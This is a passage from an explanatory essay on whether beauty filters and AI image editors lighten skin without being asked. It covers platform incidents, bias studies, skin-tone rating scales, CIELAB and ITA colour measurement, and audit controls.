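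The "hot" filter resembles today's editors more closely than film or a phone's beauty mode does, because a network learned its effect from examples. Its users had at least asked to look more attractive, though not to have lighter skin, so using it was like giving an editor a vague instruction such as "professional".

### Platforms that altered faces unasked

Some users had their faces altered without asking for it. In late May 2021 the artist Tori Dawn, who had more than 300,000 TikTok followers, drew attention to an effect in the app that slimmed and softened people's faces. *TikTokers claim the app added a 'beauty filter' without their permission* (Waite, 2021) describes how users demonstrated the effect by covering the upper half of their face with a hand, then taking the hand away to show their features change shape. They were unable to turn the effect off, reportedly because of a bug.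 The complaints were mainly about face shape, so the episode is evidence of unrequested reshaping, not of skin lightening.

Four years later, YouTube altered videos deliberately. In *YouTube secretly used AI to edit people’s videos* (Germain, 2025), the music YouTuber Rick Beato says his hair looked strange in a recent video and he almost seemed to be wearing make-up. Users had been posting close-ups of odd-looking body parts since at least June. In some videos skin was sharper in places and smoother in others, and ears could warp. In August YouTube confirmed that it was experimenting on some of its short videos to "unblur, denoise and improve clarity". A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had not used generative AI (article reproduced in the AI Incident Database).

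Nobody in these reports says that YouTube lightened anyone's skin, and a program meant to reduce noise could smooth a face even if its makers had no beauty ideal in mind. The affected creators objected mainly to the lack of consent. Beato's friend Rhett Shull, another musician, said the result looked AI-generated and might reduce his audience's trust in him. Beato was forgiving and had "nothing but good things to say" about YouTube.

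YouTube compared its video processing to what a smartphone does when it records a video. The comparison fails, as TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* points out, because a phone makes its changes before the user sees the picture, whereas YouTube altered videos that creators had already approved and uploaded. Google, which owns YouTube, wrote in 2020 that people should choose whether and when their appearance is changed in a picture.

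YouTube promised an opt-out within days of the BBC's report, and its help page *Video & audio quality enhancements* now explains how to use it. Creators can untick a box to stop visual enhancements on future uploads, but not on videos already posted. YouTube may still apply enhancements automatically, including adjustments to brightness or colour. Creators have to turn enhancement off on YouTube, even though Google made retouching opt-in on its phones.

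### What filters did to faces of different races

Social media filters began as a gimmick that made people look like animals or gave them moustaches. By 2021 many young people, especially teenage girls, were using filters that reshaped and recoloured their faces to look more like models, according to MIT Technology Review's *Beauty filters are changing the way young girls see themselves* (2021).

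*Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (Riccio and Oliver, 2022), the main measurement from this period, tested whether such filters made people of every race look whiter. It used FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with seven racial groups, and a second collection in which eight popular Instagram filters had beautified the same faces. Riccio and Oliver drew 5,000 faces at random from each group, then ran the original and filtered versions through two programs that guess a person's race from a photo, DeepFace and one released with FairFace.

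For each photo, the programs score the label "White". The table shows the average score out of 100, before and after filtering.

| Group, as labelled in FairFace | DeepFace: before | DeepFace: after | FairFace: before | FairFace: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| East Asian | 10.8 | 14.0 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Indian | 10.1 | 15.1 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Latino | 20.7 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
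| Middle Eastern | 27.7 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.9 | 12.5 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| White | 53.5 | 57.9 | 76.4 | 81.4 |

The score rose in every group with both programs. Most of the increases were modest, and with FairFace the increase for Southeast Asian faces was less than a point. Faces already labelled white also scored as whiter, which fits Riccio and Oliver's conclusion that the filters push everyone toward a single standard of beauty based on white people.

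However, these classifiers can use any visible feature, not just skin tone, including the shape of the nose and the size of the eyes, and beauty filters often change both. The score could therefore rise even if the skin stayed the same colour. Riccio and Oliver did not measure skin colour, and they planned further work to find out which features caused the shift.

The programs were also inaccurate. Before filtering, the FairFace program correctly identified only 15.7% of Southeast Asian faces and gave Indian faces an average "White" score of 42. After filtering, it got better at recognising Latino faces, by almost 16 points, which a simple drift toward white does not explain. Riccio and Oliver acknowledge that some of the bias may lie in the classifiers. It would have helped to blur the same photos slightly, without beautifying them, and see whether the scores still rose.

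The size of the effect is also uncertain because the photos were only about 300 pixels across, which limited what the filters could do. Riccio and Oliver expected larger shifts in sharper images. Their study is still good evidence that popular filters of 2022 moved faces in a consistent direction, but its numbers cannot be applied to today's image editors, which work differently.

Beauty filters also made faces more attractive to viewers, as their makers promised. In *Lookism*, Gulati, Lepri and Oliver (2024) had 2,748 people rate photographs from a set of 462 faces and their filtered versions. The participants did not know that half the pictures they saw had a filter. The filter raised perceived attractiveness for all but 3% of the images. The study did not measure skin tone, so it doesn't show whether lighter skin contributed. But the result helps explain why a company might leave such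 an effect switched on.

### From a fixed effect to a new face

An ordinary beauty filter applies the same adjustments to every face, such as a set amount of smoothing or a narrower jaw. Even if its maker keeps the code secret, anyone can test it by applying it to the same photo twice or by turning it on and off. In 2021, TikTok users could expose the effect using one hand. Google could switch retouching from on to off because it was a separate step in its camera app.

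Some filter-era tools already used AI to alter faces. FaceApp's network had learned what "hot" meant without anyone at the company having to specify pale skin. TikTok's Bold Glamour filter, popular in 2023, reportedly used AI to remould the whole face, and TikTok declined to discuss its design for OPB's *Does the 'Bold Glamour' filter push unrealistic beauty standards?* (2023). Bold Glamour was still a named effect that users chose, and the app marked videos made with it.

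A generative editor has no separate beauty step. It redraws the whole face, so the same picture and instruction can give a slightly paler face on one run and not on the next. Marie Claire UK's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking* describes a photo in which the writer posed as if holding a dalmatian's leash. Her boyfriend uploaded it to an AI platform to add the dog, and the platform also "enhanced" her face. She could compare the result with the original, but there was no filter to switch off. She would have needed many edits, and a way to measure how much the skin tone changed in each, to learn what the tool usually does to faces like hers.

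## How can a change in skin tone be measured?

To audit an editor, or test it systematically, researchers choose photographs of faces, write instructions, and have the editor apply each instruction to each face. Software or human raters then find the skin in the original and edited pictures and compare its tone. A poor choice at any of these steps can hide a real change in skin tone or suggest one that didn't happen.

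### Choosing faces and instructions

Seo and colleagues took their source photos from FairFace, the collection that Riccio and Oliver used to test Instagram filters. They chose 84 portraits, one for every combination of seven racial labels, two genders and six age groups, and kept only sharp, evenly lit pictures of people facing the camera. They edited each portrait with the same twenty instructions in three editors, which produced 5,040 pictures. Because the instructions were identical, differences in wording cannot explain a difference between the results for light and dark faces.

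The design is sound, but each racial group has only twelve people, and race is a rough guide to skin tone. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang) notes that people within one ethnic group can differ widely in colour. An audit of lightening would do better to choose faces by skin tone, with many at both ends of the range, though such faces are scarce. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) ran a skin-tone classifier over several popular face collections. None had many people in the darker half of the range, and the very lightest skin was also rare.

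Google has published a small collection that does cover the whole range, which Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. It has 1,515 photos of 19 people, each photographed within four hours in different poses and lighting. Nineteen people cannot represent everyone, but an auditor could use these photos to test an editor on the same person in good and bad light.

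Changes in skin tone are harder to measure when the instruction also changes the scene. One of Seo and colleagues' prompts asks for a medical specialist performing a complex procedure. Skin looks different under operating lights, so a paler face in that picture might be accurate. A change in lighting would not explain a lighter face if the editor was only asked to remove a flower from the person's hand.

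### Scales for human raters

Raters need a scale of shades to compare a face with. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced the best-known scale in 1975 to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Type I "always burns and never tans", while type VI "never burns". The original scale had four types and covered only white skin, and he later added the two darkest types. Doctors judged a patient's type partly from their hair, eyes and history of sunburn, and a photograph cannot show whether someone burns.

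Researchers who test software on photos adopted the Fitzpatrick scale, especially after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used it in *Gender Shades* to show that commercial programs often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. The scale has so few types for brown and black skin that an editor could make a dark face much lighter without changing its type.

The colorism researcher Ellis Monk designed the Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google released in 2022. It represents perceived skin tone with ten shades from light to dark, shown as flat patches or shaded balls. The number of shades is a compromise, as Schumann and colleagues think the 36 shades of an older chart would overburden raters and reduce agreement.

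Raters using the Monk scale tend to agree on which faces are darker but not on the exact step. Matias and colleagues had three people rate 1,000 individuals. On average, two raters chose the same step 38.8% of the time and came within one step of each other 88% of the time.

Ratings can also depend on where the raters live. Schumann and colleagues asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to rate the same portraits. The two groups differed significantly on a few pictures. In one example, the Indian photographers mostly chose steps 3 to 5, while the Americans chose 5 to 7. The team then hired trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, and took the median of 25 ratings per picture. That median was within one step of Monk's own rating for all but one of the 19 people. The team recommends ten ratings for difficult photos, two from each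 of five regions. Most studies collect three.

Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, found that the design of a rating task affects the answers. They had 165 people in the United States rate pictures on either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale, and the choice of scale made no significant difference to agreement. Raters agreed more when they could see a face than when they saw only a patch of skin, perhaps because the face gave them more context or because they were partly rating the person's race. The order of the shades, light to dark or dark to light, affected how sure each rater was. The researchers also reviewed 50 computer-vision papers, of which only nine described the rating process, analysed the raters' disagreement and gave the distribution of skin tones.

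A lightening of one Monk step is no larger than the usual disagreement between two raters, so a one-step difference means very little if one person rates the original and another rates the edit. An audit of image editors would do better to show raters both pictures side by side, without saying which is the original, and ask which face has lighter skin.

### AI models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so auditors often use a vision-language judge, an AI model that scores images against a written rubric. Seo and colleagues used two, from different companies, and checked them against human raters on a sample. The human ratings showed less lightening than the models' ratings did.

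*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) tested how well models of this kind recognise skin tone. The test set has 7,299 images in six categories from "dark" to "pale", and at least four of six raters had to agree on each label. Five open models chose the right category 40 to 49% of the time and tended to classify people as lighter than they were. A program that used only the colour of the skin pixels was right 25% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. A classifier that Lu trained on part of the collection was right 74% of the time on the rest.

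These scores have several limitations. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. Lu asked each model for a one-word description and then translated words such as "Caucasian" into a category, so some errors may come from the translation. About three quarters of the images came from an image generator. But the direction of the errors is worrying for an audit, because a model that mistakes tan skin for light skin can easily miss an edit that turns tan skin light. Lu also asked the models for colour values, but this failed in most cases, so the models can't replace a colour measurement.

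Researchers have reported nearly perfect scores for some skin-tone classifiers, but Matias and colleagues show that such scores can be misleading. When they put photos of the same person in both the training and the test data, their classifier scored 90%. The same classifier scored 36% on people who were not in the training data, probably because it had learned to recognise individuals. A version trained without this flaw chose the exact Monk step 43% of the time and came within one step 87% of the time, about as often as their human raters agreed with one another.

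### Skin colour in numbers

An audit can avoid categories by measuring colour. This is more promising than the 25% score in Lu's test suggests. A program that classifies a stranger's skin from a single photo has to separate pigment from lighting, but an auditor has two pictures of the same person and needs only the difference between them. A warm lamp affects both pictures equally, provided the editor doesn't change the lighting.

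To measure skin tone, a program first has to find the skin. In one method, described in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), software places 468 points on the face, uses them to outline the cheeks, jaw, nose and forehead, and cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. It then sorts the remaining pixels into four groups of similar colour and averages the largest groups, using as many as it needs to cover at least 36% of the skin. This keeps a shiny nose or a deep shadow from distorting the result.

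The usual way to express the colour is CIELAB, the colour space of Zeng's study, which the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* axis runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Equal distances in this space look roughly equally large to people, which is not true of the red, green and blue values in an image file. The simplest colour difference, or Delta E, is the straight-line distance between two colours:

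$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

Balestri used a newer formula, CIEDE2000, which corrects some of the remaining unevenness.

Dermatologists and cosmetics researchers often reduce skin colour to a single number, the individual typology angle:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

A lower individual typology angle (ITA) means darker skin. Like the first Fitzpatrick types, ITA began as a tool for studying how white people tan. It uses only lightness and yellowness, and its inventors acknowledged in 1991 that other populations would also need the red-green axis (a*).

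A measure that leaves out a*, such as ITA, can miss an obvious change. *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (2026) compares two versions of a small retouching program on 70,000 portraits. The new version largely removed a green cast from degraded photos. On clean photos, which had little or no green cast, it shifted skin 5 to 6.5 points toward magenta along the a* axis. That shift alone would not have changed any face's ITA.

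Thong and colleagues therefore add the hue angle, which describes where skin lies between red (0 degrees) and yellow (90 degrees):

$$h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

One method combines the hue angle with L* rather than with ITA, because ITA and the hue angle are both calculated from b* and would overlap. It classes skin as light when L* is above 60, and as yellow rather than red when the hue angle is above 55 degrees.

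Thong and colleagues used these two measures to examine 70,000 photos in a standard collection called FFHQ. About 66% showed light skin, as others had suspected, but 82% also showed reddish skin, and fewer than 5% showed skin that was both dark and yellowish. Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced nearly the same proportions. The researchers also tested the program that Twitter used to crop photos. Given a picture with two faces, it chose the lighter face over the darker one about 61% of the time, and the redder face over the yellower one about 58% of the time. When they made the skin in photos redder, Microsoft's software labelled more unsmiling people as smiling, and its accuracy on unsmiling people fell from 81% to 70%. A scale that runs only from light to dark would not have shown these effects of hue.

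Hue matters for image editors too. The yellow undertones that Rona Wang missed in her AI headshot were a matter of hue, not lightness.

### A worked example

Suppose an editor replaces the background of a photo of a woman with medium-dark skin, and the auditor measures the colour of her cheeks before and after.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* (lightness) | 40 | 48 | +8 |
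| a* (green to red) | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| b* (blue to yellow) | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| ITA | −29° | −7° | +22° |
| Hue angle | 50.2° | 50.5° | +0.3° |
| ITA category | brown | brown | none |

The original's angle is arctan((40 − 50) / 18), or about −29 degrees, and the edit's is arctan((48 − 50) / 17), or about −7 degrees. The colour difference is √(64 + 1 + 1), or about 8.1. People can usually see a difference of two or three between colours side by side, so someone comparing the two photos would probably notice this one.

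A common set of six ITA categories labels everything from −30 to 10 degrees "brown". Both of this woman's values fall in that range, so an audit that recorded only categories would report no change. With b* at 18, the brown category covers nearly 14 points of lightness. The same audit could also count a change that hardly anyone could see, because at that b* skin moves from "brown" to "tan" when L* rises from 53 to 54.

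The colour difference does not show the direction of a change. If the editor had darkened her skin by eight points, it would also have been about 8.1. An audit needs the signed change in L* to show lightening and the hue angle to show whether the skin also became redder or yellower.

A change in ITA shows whether skin became lighter or darker, but it can mislead an auditor who compares light and dark faces, because the angle changes fastest near L* 50. If L* rises by eight points while b* stays at 18, skin that starts at L* 40 gains almost 23 degrees, while skin that starts at L* 65 gains only 12. An editor that lightened both equally would appear to lighten the darker skin nearly twice as much.

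A change in yellowness alone also distorts ITA, in opposite directions for light and dark skin. If an editor lowers b* from 18 to 12 and leaves lightness unchanged, the ITA of the light face rises from 40 to 51 degrees, as though the skin had become lighter, while the ITA of the dark face falls from −29 to −40 degrees, as though it had become darker. Auditors who report ITA should therefore report L* as well.

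### Light, make-up and the camera

Lu distinguishes a person's true skin tone from the apparent tone in a picture, which depends on the light and the camera. Matias and colleagues note that someone at the darkest of the Monk scale's ten steps may look like step 3 under intense light.

An editor can therefore change apparent skin tone without treating skin differently from the rest of the picture. It may brighten a dim photo or correct the white balance, removing the colour of the light so that white objects look white. If the photo was taken under a yellowish lamp, that correction makes skin less yellow. This might explain why Wang's undertones are missing from her edited photo, but not why her eyes are blue in it.

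Make-up also changes the measured colour. If an editor adds blusher while lightening the face, the redder cheeks may partly cancel the lightening in the average. A phone's software may also have retouched the source photo, in which case the "before" measurement already includes some beautification and the editor has less left to change.

Balestri tried to remove the effect of lighting in a study of two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He ran four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each on both generators, producing 3,200 pictures. Before measuring skin tone, the program evened out the contrast, then corrected the white balance using only the background, treating its brightest pixels as white. Many automatic methods assume that a whole picture averages out to grey, which would wrongly adjust the colours of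 a close-up full of warm-toned skin.

The two models had different defaults. The average Monk step was between 3.4 and 3.9 for GPT Image, depending on the prompt, and between 4.2 and 5.1 for Gemini. About 90% of the people in GPT Image's pictures had one of the two lightest Fitzpatrick skin types. A face-analysis program classified more than 96% of all the people as white. About 94% of the people in Gemini's pictures looked like women, and 71% of those in GPT Image's looked like men.

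The skin-tone results suggest that the correction did not remove everything. For the prompt "a person", Gemini's images averaged step 5.1, about the middle of the Monk scale, although DeepFace labelled nearly all the people in them white. Balestri noticed that the women often wore blusher and warm make-up, which may have made their skin measure darker, and concedes that the method cannot separate make-up from pigment. The race labels are also doubtful, because DeepFace is one of the two error-prone programs in Riccio and Oliver's study of filters.

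Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) dealt with lighting differently in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They asked for a standard ID photo, with a neutral expression and a clean background, in every prompt, and measured skin in CIELAB values instead of categories. Of their three generators, Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced the lightest and most uniform skin. The ID photo request works for pictures made from scratch, but it would spoil an audit of editors, because "make this look like an ID photo" is a vague request about the person's looks.

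### Controls

Balestri's use of the background suggests a simple control for testing editors. The auditor measures both the skin and a patch that the edit should not affect, such as a grey wall, before and after the edit. If both become lighter, the editor has probably brightened the whole picture.

The auditor cannot just subtract one change from the other, because L* does not rise in proportion to light. A brighter exposure multiplies the light from every surface by the same factor, which multiplies L* + 16 by a constant. Suppose that in the worked example the wall behind the woman went from L* 60 to 65. Then L* + 16 rose from 76 to 81, a factor of 1.066. The same brightening would take her skin from L* 40 to about 43.7. It actually reached 48, so about 4.3 of the 8 points affected her skin and not the wall. (The sum is approximate, since software often adjusts contrast too.)

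This control fails if the editor replaces the wall with a beach. Evening out the contrast, as Balestri did, is also risky in a before-and-after comparison, because the program adjusts each picture separately and could remove part of the change the auditor wants to measure.

Another useful control is to instruct the editor to change nothing. Any remaining difference comes from compressing the photo and generating it again, or from something the editor does to every picture. If skin gets lighter even then, the editor lightens it by default. If it gets lighter only when the instruction says "professional", that word is causing the change. The magenta shift in the retouching program was found in a similar way, on photos that needed no correction. The control can be falsely reassuring, though, if an editor returns a copy of the photo, as FLUX 3 nearly did in Ilyosbekov's facelift test.

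The auditor should also repeat each edit with several seeds, since chance alone can make one result lighter than the next. If the lightness of one person's skin varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 16 runs is uncertain by about 1 point (4 divided by the square root of 16). That is precise enough to establish a lightening of eight points, but not of one. Seo and colleagues used a single seed for each editor, and they recommend seed tests and colour measurements for future work. The auditor still needs to test more people, because 100 edits of one face show only what the editor does to that face.

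### A preference for light skin, or a pull toward the average?

A well-controlled audit may find that an editor lightens dark skin without showing why. The editor may have a general bias toward lighter skin, or it may shift every face toward the average of its training photos, which would probably be fairly light if those photos resembled FFHQ. Either would lighten a dark face, but a shift toward the average would darken a very light one.

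The table gives the L* of three faces after three imaginary editors have changed them. One editor adds 5 points to every face's L*. The other two move each face's L* a fifth of the way toward a fixed target.

| L* before | Adds 5 to everyone | Pulls toward 65 | Pulls toward 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 45 | 48 |
| 65 | 70 | 65 | 68 |
| 75 | 80 | 73 | 76 |

The first two editors change the dark face in the same way, so only the lighter faces show how they differ. The third is a mixture of the two. Its target is lighter than all three people, so it lightens everyone, and dark faces most. Pulling skin tones toward such a light target in effect favors light skin.

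An auditor can therefore plot the change in L* against the original L* and find the value at which the editor switches from lightening faces to darkening them. If that value is close to the L* of the model's average face, the pull toward the average is the better explanation. If even the lightest faces become lighter, the editor is biased toward light skin.

Balestri's figures give a rough prediction to test. If each model's edits only pulled skin tones toward that model's own average, Gemini should darken people at steps 1 to 3 of the Monk scale, and GPT Image, whose average is lighter, should darken people at steps 1 and 2. These averages come from generated people, and the models might behave differently when editing photos of real ones.

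Seo and colleagues' results somewhat support a preference for lightness, since their AI judges rated the skin as lighter in 44% of edits to white people's portraits. But the audit used "white" as a racial label, so many of those faces may have been darker than the editors' average.

The plot can show a shift toward the average even if the editor has no tendency to change skin tone itself. Some faces measure as dark only because the photo was underexposed. Correcting the exposure lightens these faces and darkens overexposed ones, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. To avoid it, the auditor can sort people by a separate measurement, such as ratings of a different photo of each person, and use the original picture only to calculate the change.

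## Do current image editors lighten skin without being asked?

Seo and colleagues' audit found that three open-weight editors from 2025 lightened skin without being asked, most often in portraits of people who are not white. Human raters confirmed the difference between groups but saw much less lightening overall than the AI judges did. Nobody appears to have published before-and-after measurements of skin tone for the leading commercial services.

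### What the audit found

Seo and colleagues ran their 84 portraits through FLUX.2-dev from Black Forest Labs, Step1X-Edit-v1p2 from the Chinese company Stepfun, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 from Alibaba. Ten of their twenty instructions give the person an occupation. One begins "Present the person as a senior executive leading a Fortune 500 company" and also asks for formal clothes and a confident posture. The other ten concern age, disability or need, and some have little to do with the face, such as "Place the person near a public transportation priority seating sign". None mentions race or skin tone, although the instruction to make the person thirty years older mentions skin texture.

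Two AI models, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, compared each edited picture with its original and scored the change in skin tone from 1 to 5, where 3 means no change, 4 means slightly lighter and 5 means at least two shades lighter. Depending on the editor, 62 to 71% of the pictures scored above 3. The rate was 72 to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people.

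The seven racial groups had equal numbers of portraits, so the totals imply that the editors lightened at least 70% of the Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian portraits on average. That is about as often as they lightened those of Black and Indian people, which is a little surprising because the people in these groups differ a good deal in skin tone.

Some pictures must have become darker. If at least 62% of an editor's pictures scored 4 or 5 and the rest scored at least 3, its average would be at least 3.62. The actual averages were 3.51 for Step1X-Edit and 3.52 for Qwen-Image-Edit. Probably at least one picture in ten became darker.

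The individual cases that Seo and colleagues describe are more striking than the averages. When an editor turned a Black woman in her thirties into a chief executive, it changed her skin from deep brown to medium tan and altered the texture of her hair. When an Indian man in his fifties was edited into a surgeon, his nose became narrower and the edit received the highest score for skin lightening.

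The judges also scored how much the person's race seemed to change, from 1 (the same) to 5 (a complete change). The table gives the percentage of edits that scored 3 or more, meaning at least some features had changed enough to make the person's race ambiguous.

| Label of the portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.7 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| East Asian | 5.4 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
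| Indian | 8.8 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Latino | 14.2 | 11.7 | 15.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| White | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Across the three editors, the rate was 14% for Indian portraits and 1% for white ones, about seven pictures out of 720. Seo and colleagues think the editors drift toward "White-presenting" faces when the instruction leaves a person's looks open. The table is consistent with this but can't prove it alone, because the score does not record which race a face moved toward. The order of the groups also varies between editors, which suggests that each model has its own tendencies. Qwen-Image-Edit changed Southeast Asian faces most. Apart from white and East Asian faces, it changed Black faces least.

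Step1X-Edit's lower numbers may partly reflect that it edited the photos less, since an editor that returns a photo nearly unchanged won't change the person's race. The judges found that it ignored or barely carried out 21.6% of the instructions, compared with 6.2% for FLUX.2-dev and 3.0% for Qwen-Image-Edit.

### What human raters saw

Seo and colleagues then recruited 30 people through Prolific, a research recruitment website. Three of them rated each of 500 pictures from the audit on the same scales. Participants also rated 500 pictures from a test of a possible fix, which added a description of the person's looks to the instruction. The table compares average skin tone scores for the 500 audit pictures, where 3 again means no change.

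| Editor | AI judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 |

The human averages are still on the lighter side for all three editors, but only about a third as far above 3 ("no change") as the judges' averages. A score of 3.2 could mean that one rating in five was "slightly lighter" and the rest were "no change", or that 40% of ratings were on the lighter side and 20% on the darker side. Either way, it would be a mistake to quote the 62 to 71% as the share of edits in which an ordinary person would notice lighter skin.

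The difference between racial groups remained. Seo and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would produce. They found H = 24.7 (p < 0.001), so with seven groups, chance alone would produce an H this large less than once in a thousand tries. They also found a difference when they separately compared white portraits with all the others (p = 0.020).

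These tests show that a difference exists but give little information about its size. If the Kruskal–Wallis test covered the 500 pictures, an H of 24.7 means the racial label accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks. The 500 pictures also came from just 84 portraits, about six each. Edits of the same man's portrait are not independent cases, so the p-values are probably too small.

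### Why the judges and the raters disagree

Part of the gap may come from rounding. When the two judges' scores differed by one point, Seo and colleagues averaged them and rounded up, toward the lighter score. A picture therefore counted as lightened if one judge scored "no change" and the other "slightly lighter", but as unchanged if one scored "no change" and the other "slightly darker".

Suppose an editor never alters skin tone, and each judge independently answers "no change" 60% of the time, "slightly lighter" 20% and "slightly darker" 20%. Under this rule (and using Gemini's score when the two differ by two points, as Seo and colleagues did), 32% of the pictures would count as lightened and only 8% as darkened. Real judges looking at the same picture probably agree more often than that, so the true distortion should be smaller, but it is always toward lightening.

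The rounding is unlikely to explain the gap between groups, since it should raise every group's rate. A more serious problem for that comparison is that the prompt told the AI judges the race, gender and age of the person in each portrait. A model trained on text about whitewashing might be more likely to report lightening when the prompt says the person is Black. The human raters' questions didn't include these labels, so their finding matters more than its modest size suggests. The prompt also required the AI judges to describe differences in skin tone before scoring, and a model required to do that is likely to report some.

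The human raters may instead have understated the change. Each task contained 100 pairs of pictures with five questions per pair and took an estimated 25 to 30 minutes, or 15 to 18 seconds per pair. Random clicks on a scale from 1 to 5 would average 3, so careless ratings pull the result toward "no change". The question also asked whether skin tone had changed "unintentionally", so a rater who saw a paler surgeon under bright operating lights could reasonably have answered no.

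The human raters and the judges look much closer on race change, with averages of 1.39 to 1.52 for the humans and 1.36 to 1.62 for the judges. This similarity is less reassuring than it seems because the lowest possible score is 1, meaning "the same," so careless ratings push the average up.

The true size of the lightening probably lies somewhere between the two sets of scores. A colour measurement would settle most of this.

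### Why white portraits became lighter too

The judges scored 44% of the edits to white portraits as lighter. The editors may tend to lighten everyone's skin, or to produce bright, evenly lit pictures in which any skin looks paler. The figure could also reflect false alarms, because the rounding rule alone can register lightening where none occurred. All three probably contribute.

If some of the 44% are false positives, then some of the 72 to 75% for Black and Indian portraits are too, so the gap of about 30 percentage points is better evidence than either number. But the gap does not prove that the editors respond to race. Pale skin has less room to become lighter, and a pull toward a fairly light average face would produce the same gap. A Black user gets the same result whatever the cause, but the remedy might differ.

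With only twelve people in each racial group, an unusual photo or two could noticeably change a group's rate. The published rates also pool all twenty instructions, so they don't show whether the editors lightened the person beside the priority seating sign as often as the person styled as a fashion model, where the instruction asks for a "polished and visually refined appearance". If they did, the lightening would be a general default. If they lightened mainly the fashion models and executives, the problem would be an association between lighter skin and glamour or status. Seo and colleagues say only that the pattern appeared in both categories of instruction.

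The researchers call the rates diagnostic evidence and warn against treating them as estimates of how often lightening happens in ordinary use or applying them to closed services. The three editors are also about a year old, and Black Forest Labs has since released FLUX 3.

### A million edits of celebrity photos

In a much larger study, *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) tested six models on about a thousand celebrity photos and evaluated about a million images. Three of the models are closed services: Google's original Nano Banana, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext Pro and ByteDance's SeedEdit 3.0. The others are FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Edit and Bagel-Edit.

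The instructions were short and specific, such as "make the person's hair color crimson red", and concerned only hair, hats, glasses and head direction. Each photo went through four instructions in a row, each applied to the result of the one before. After every step, an AI model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) recorded eight features of the person, including hair colour, hair type, beard and glasses. Any change in a feature the instruction had not mentioned counted as an "overedit".

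Half of the photos came from a collection that labels people as light- or dark-skinned. The table shows overedits per 100 instructions in the test that mixed all types of edit. It compares dark-skinned men with whichever group had the next-highest rate.

| Model | Dark-skinned men | Next-highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 39.0 | 21.5 (light-skinned men) |
| Kontext Pro | 41.4 | 24.3 (light-skinned men) |
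| Bagel-Edit | 42.8 | 29.1 (light-skinned men) |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | 46.4 | 35.0 (dark-skinned women) |
| Qwen-Edit | 52.1 | 31.6 (light-skinned men) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 101.3 | 81.1 (light-skinned men) |

Across four tests on each of six models, dark-skinned men had the highest rate in 23 of 24 results. The exception was Nano Banana adding hats and glasses, where dark-skinned women had the highest rate. Closed services can therefore also treat people differently by skin tone.

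This result does not show that the editors lighten skin. Skin tone is not among the eight features, so a model could have made every dark-skinned man two shades lighter without adding to its count of overedits. Two of the eight features are the beard and the moustache, so the models have more to get wrong on men. The AI model that recorded the features agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, and if it misread dark-skinned men more often than others, its mistakes would look like the editors' mistakes.

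Nair and colleagues also measured identity preservation by having a face-recognition model compare each edited face with other photos of the same celebrity. They name Qwen-Edit and FLUX.1-dev as the two models with consistent gender and skin-tone bias across tests. In their results, though, only FLUX.1-dev had a consistent skin-tone bias, preserving dark-skinned people's likeness worst in all four tests. It is a weak example because it lost more than 80% of the likeness for almost everyone, as its makers optimised it for generating images, not editing them. Qwen-Edit's consistent gap was between men and women. In three of the four tests it preserved light-skinned women's faces worst of all, the opposite of what Seo and colleagues' results would suggest.

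Three things could explain why the two studies' findings differ. An editor is less likely to redraw a person when asked to change a hat than when asked to change a profession. The models may also have learned celebrities' faces from their training pictures, and so reproduce them better than strangers' faces. Finally, face-recognition models are built to recognise the same person in different lighting, so they may give a high score to a face that has become noticeably paler. Good identity scores are therefore weak evidence that skin tone stayed the same.

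### Colour measurements and commercial editors

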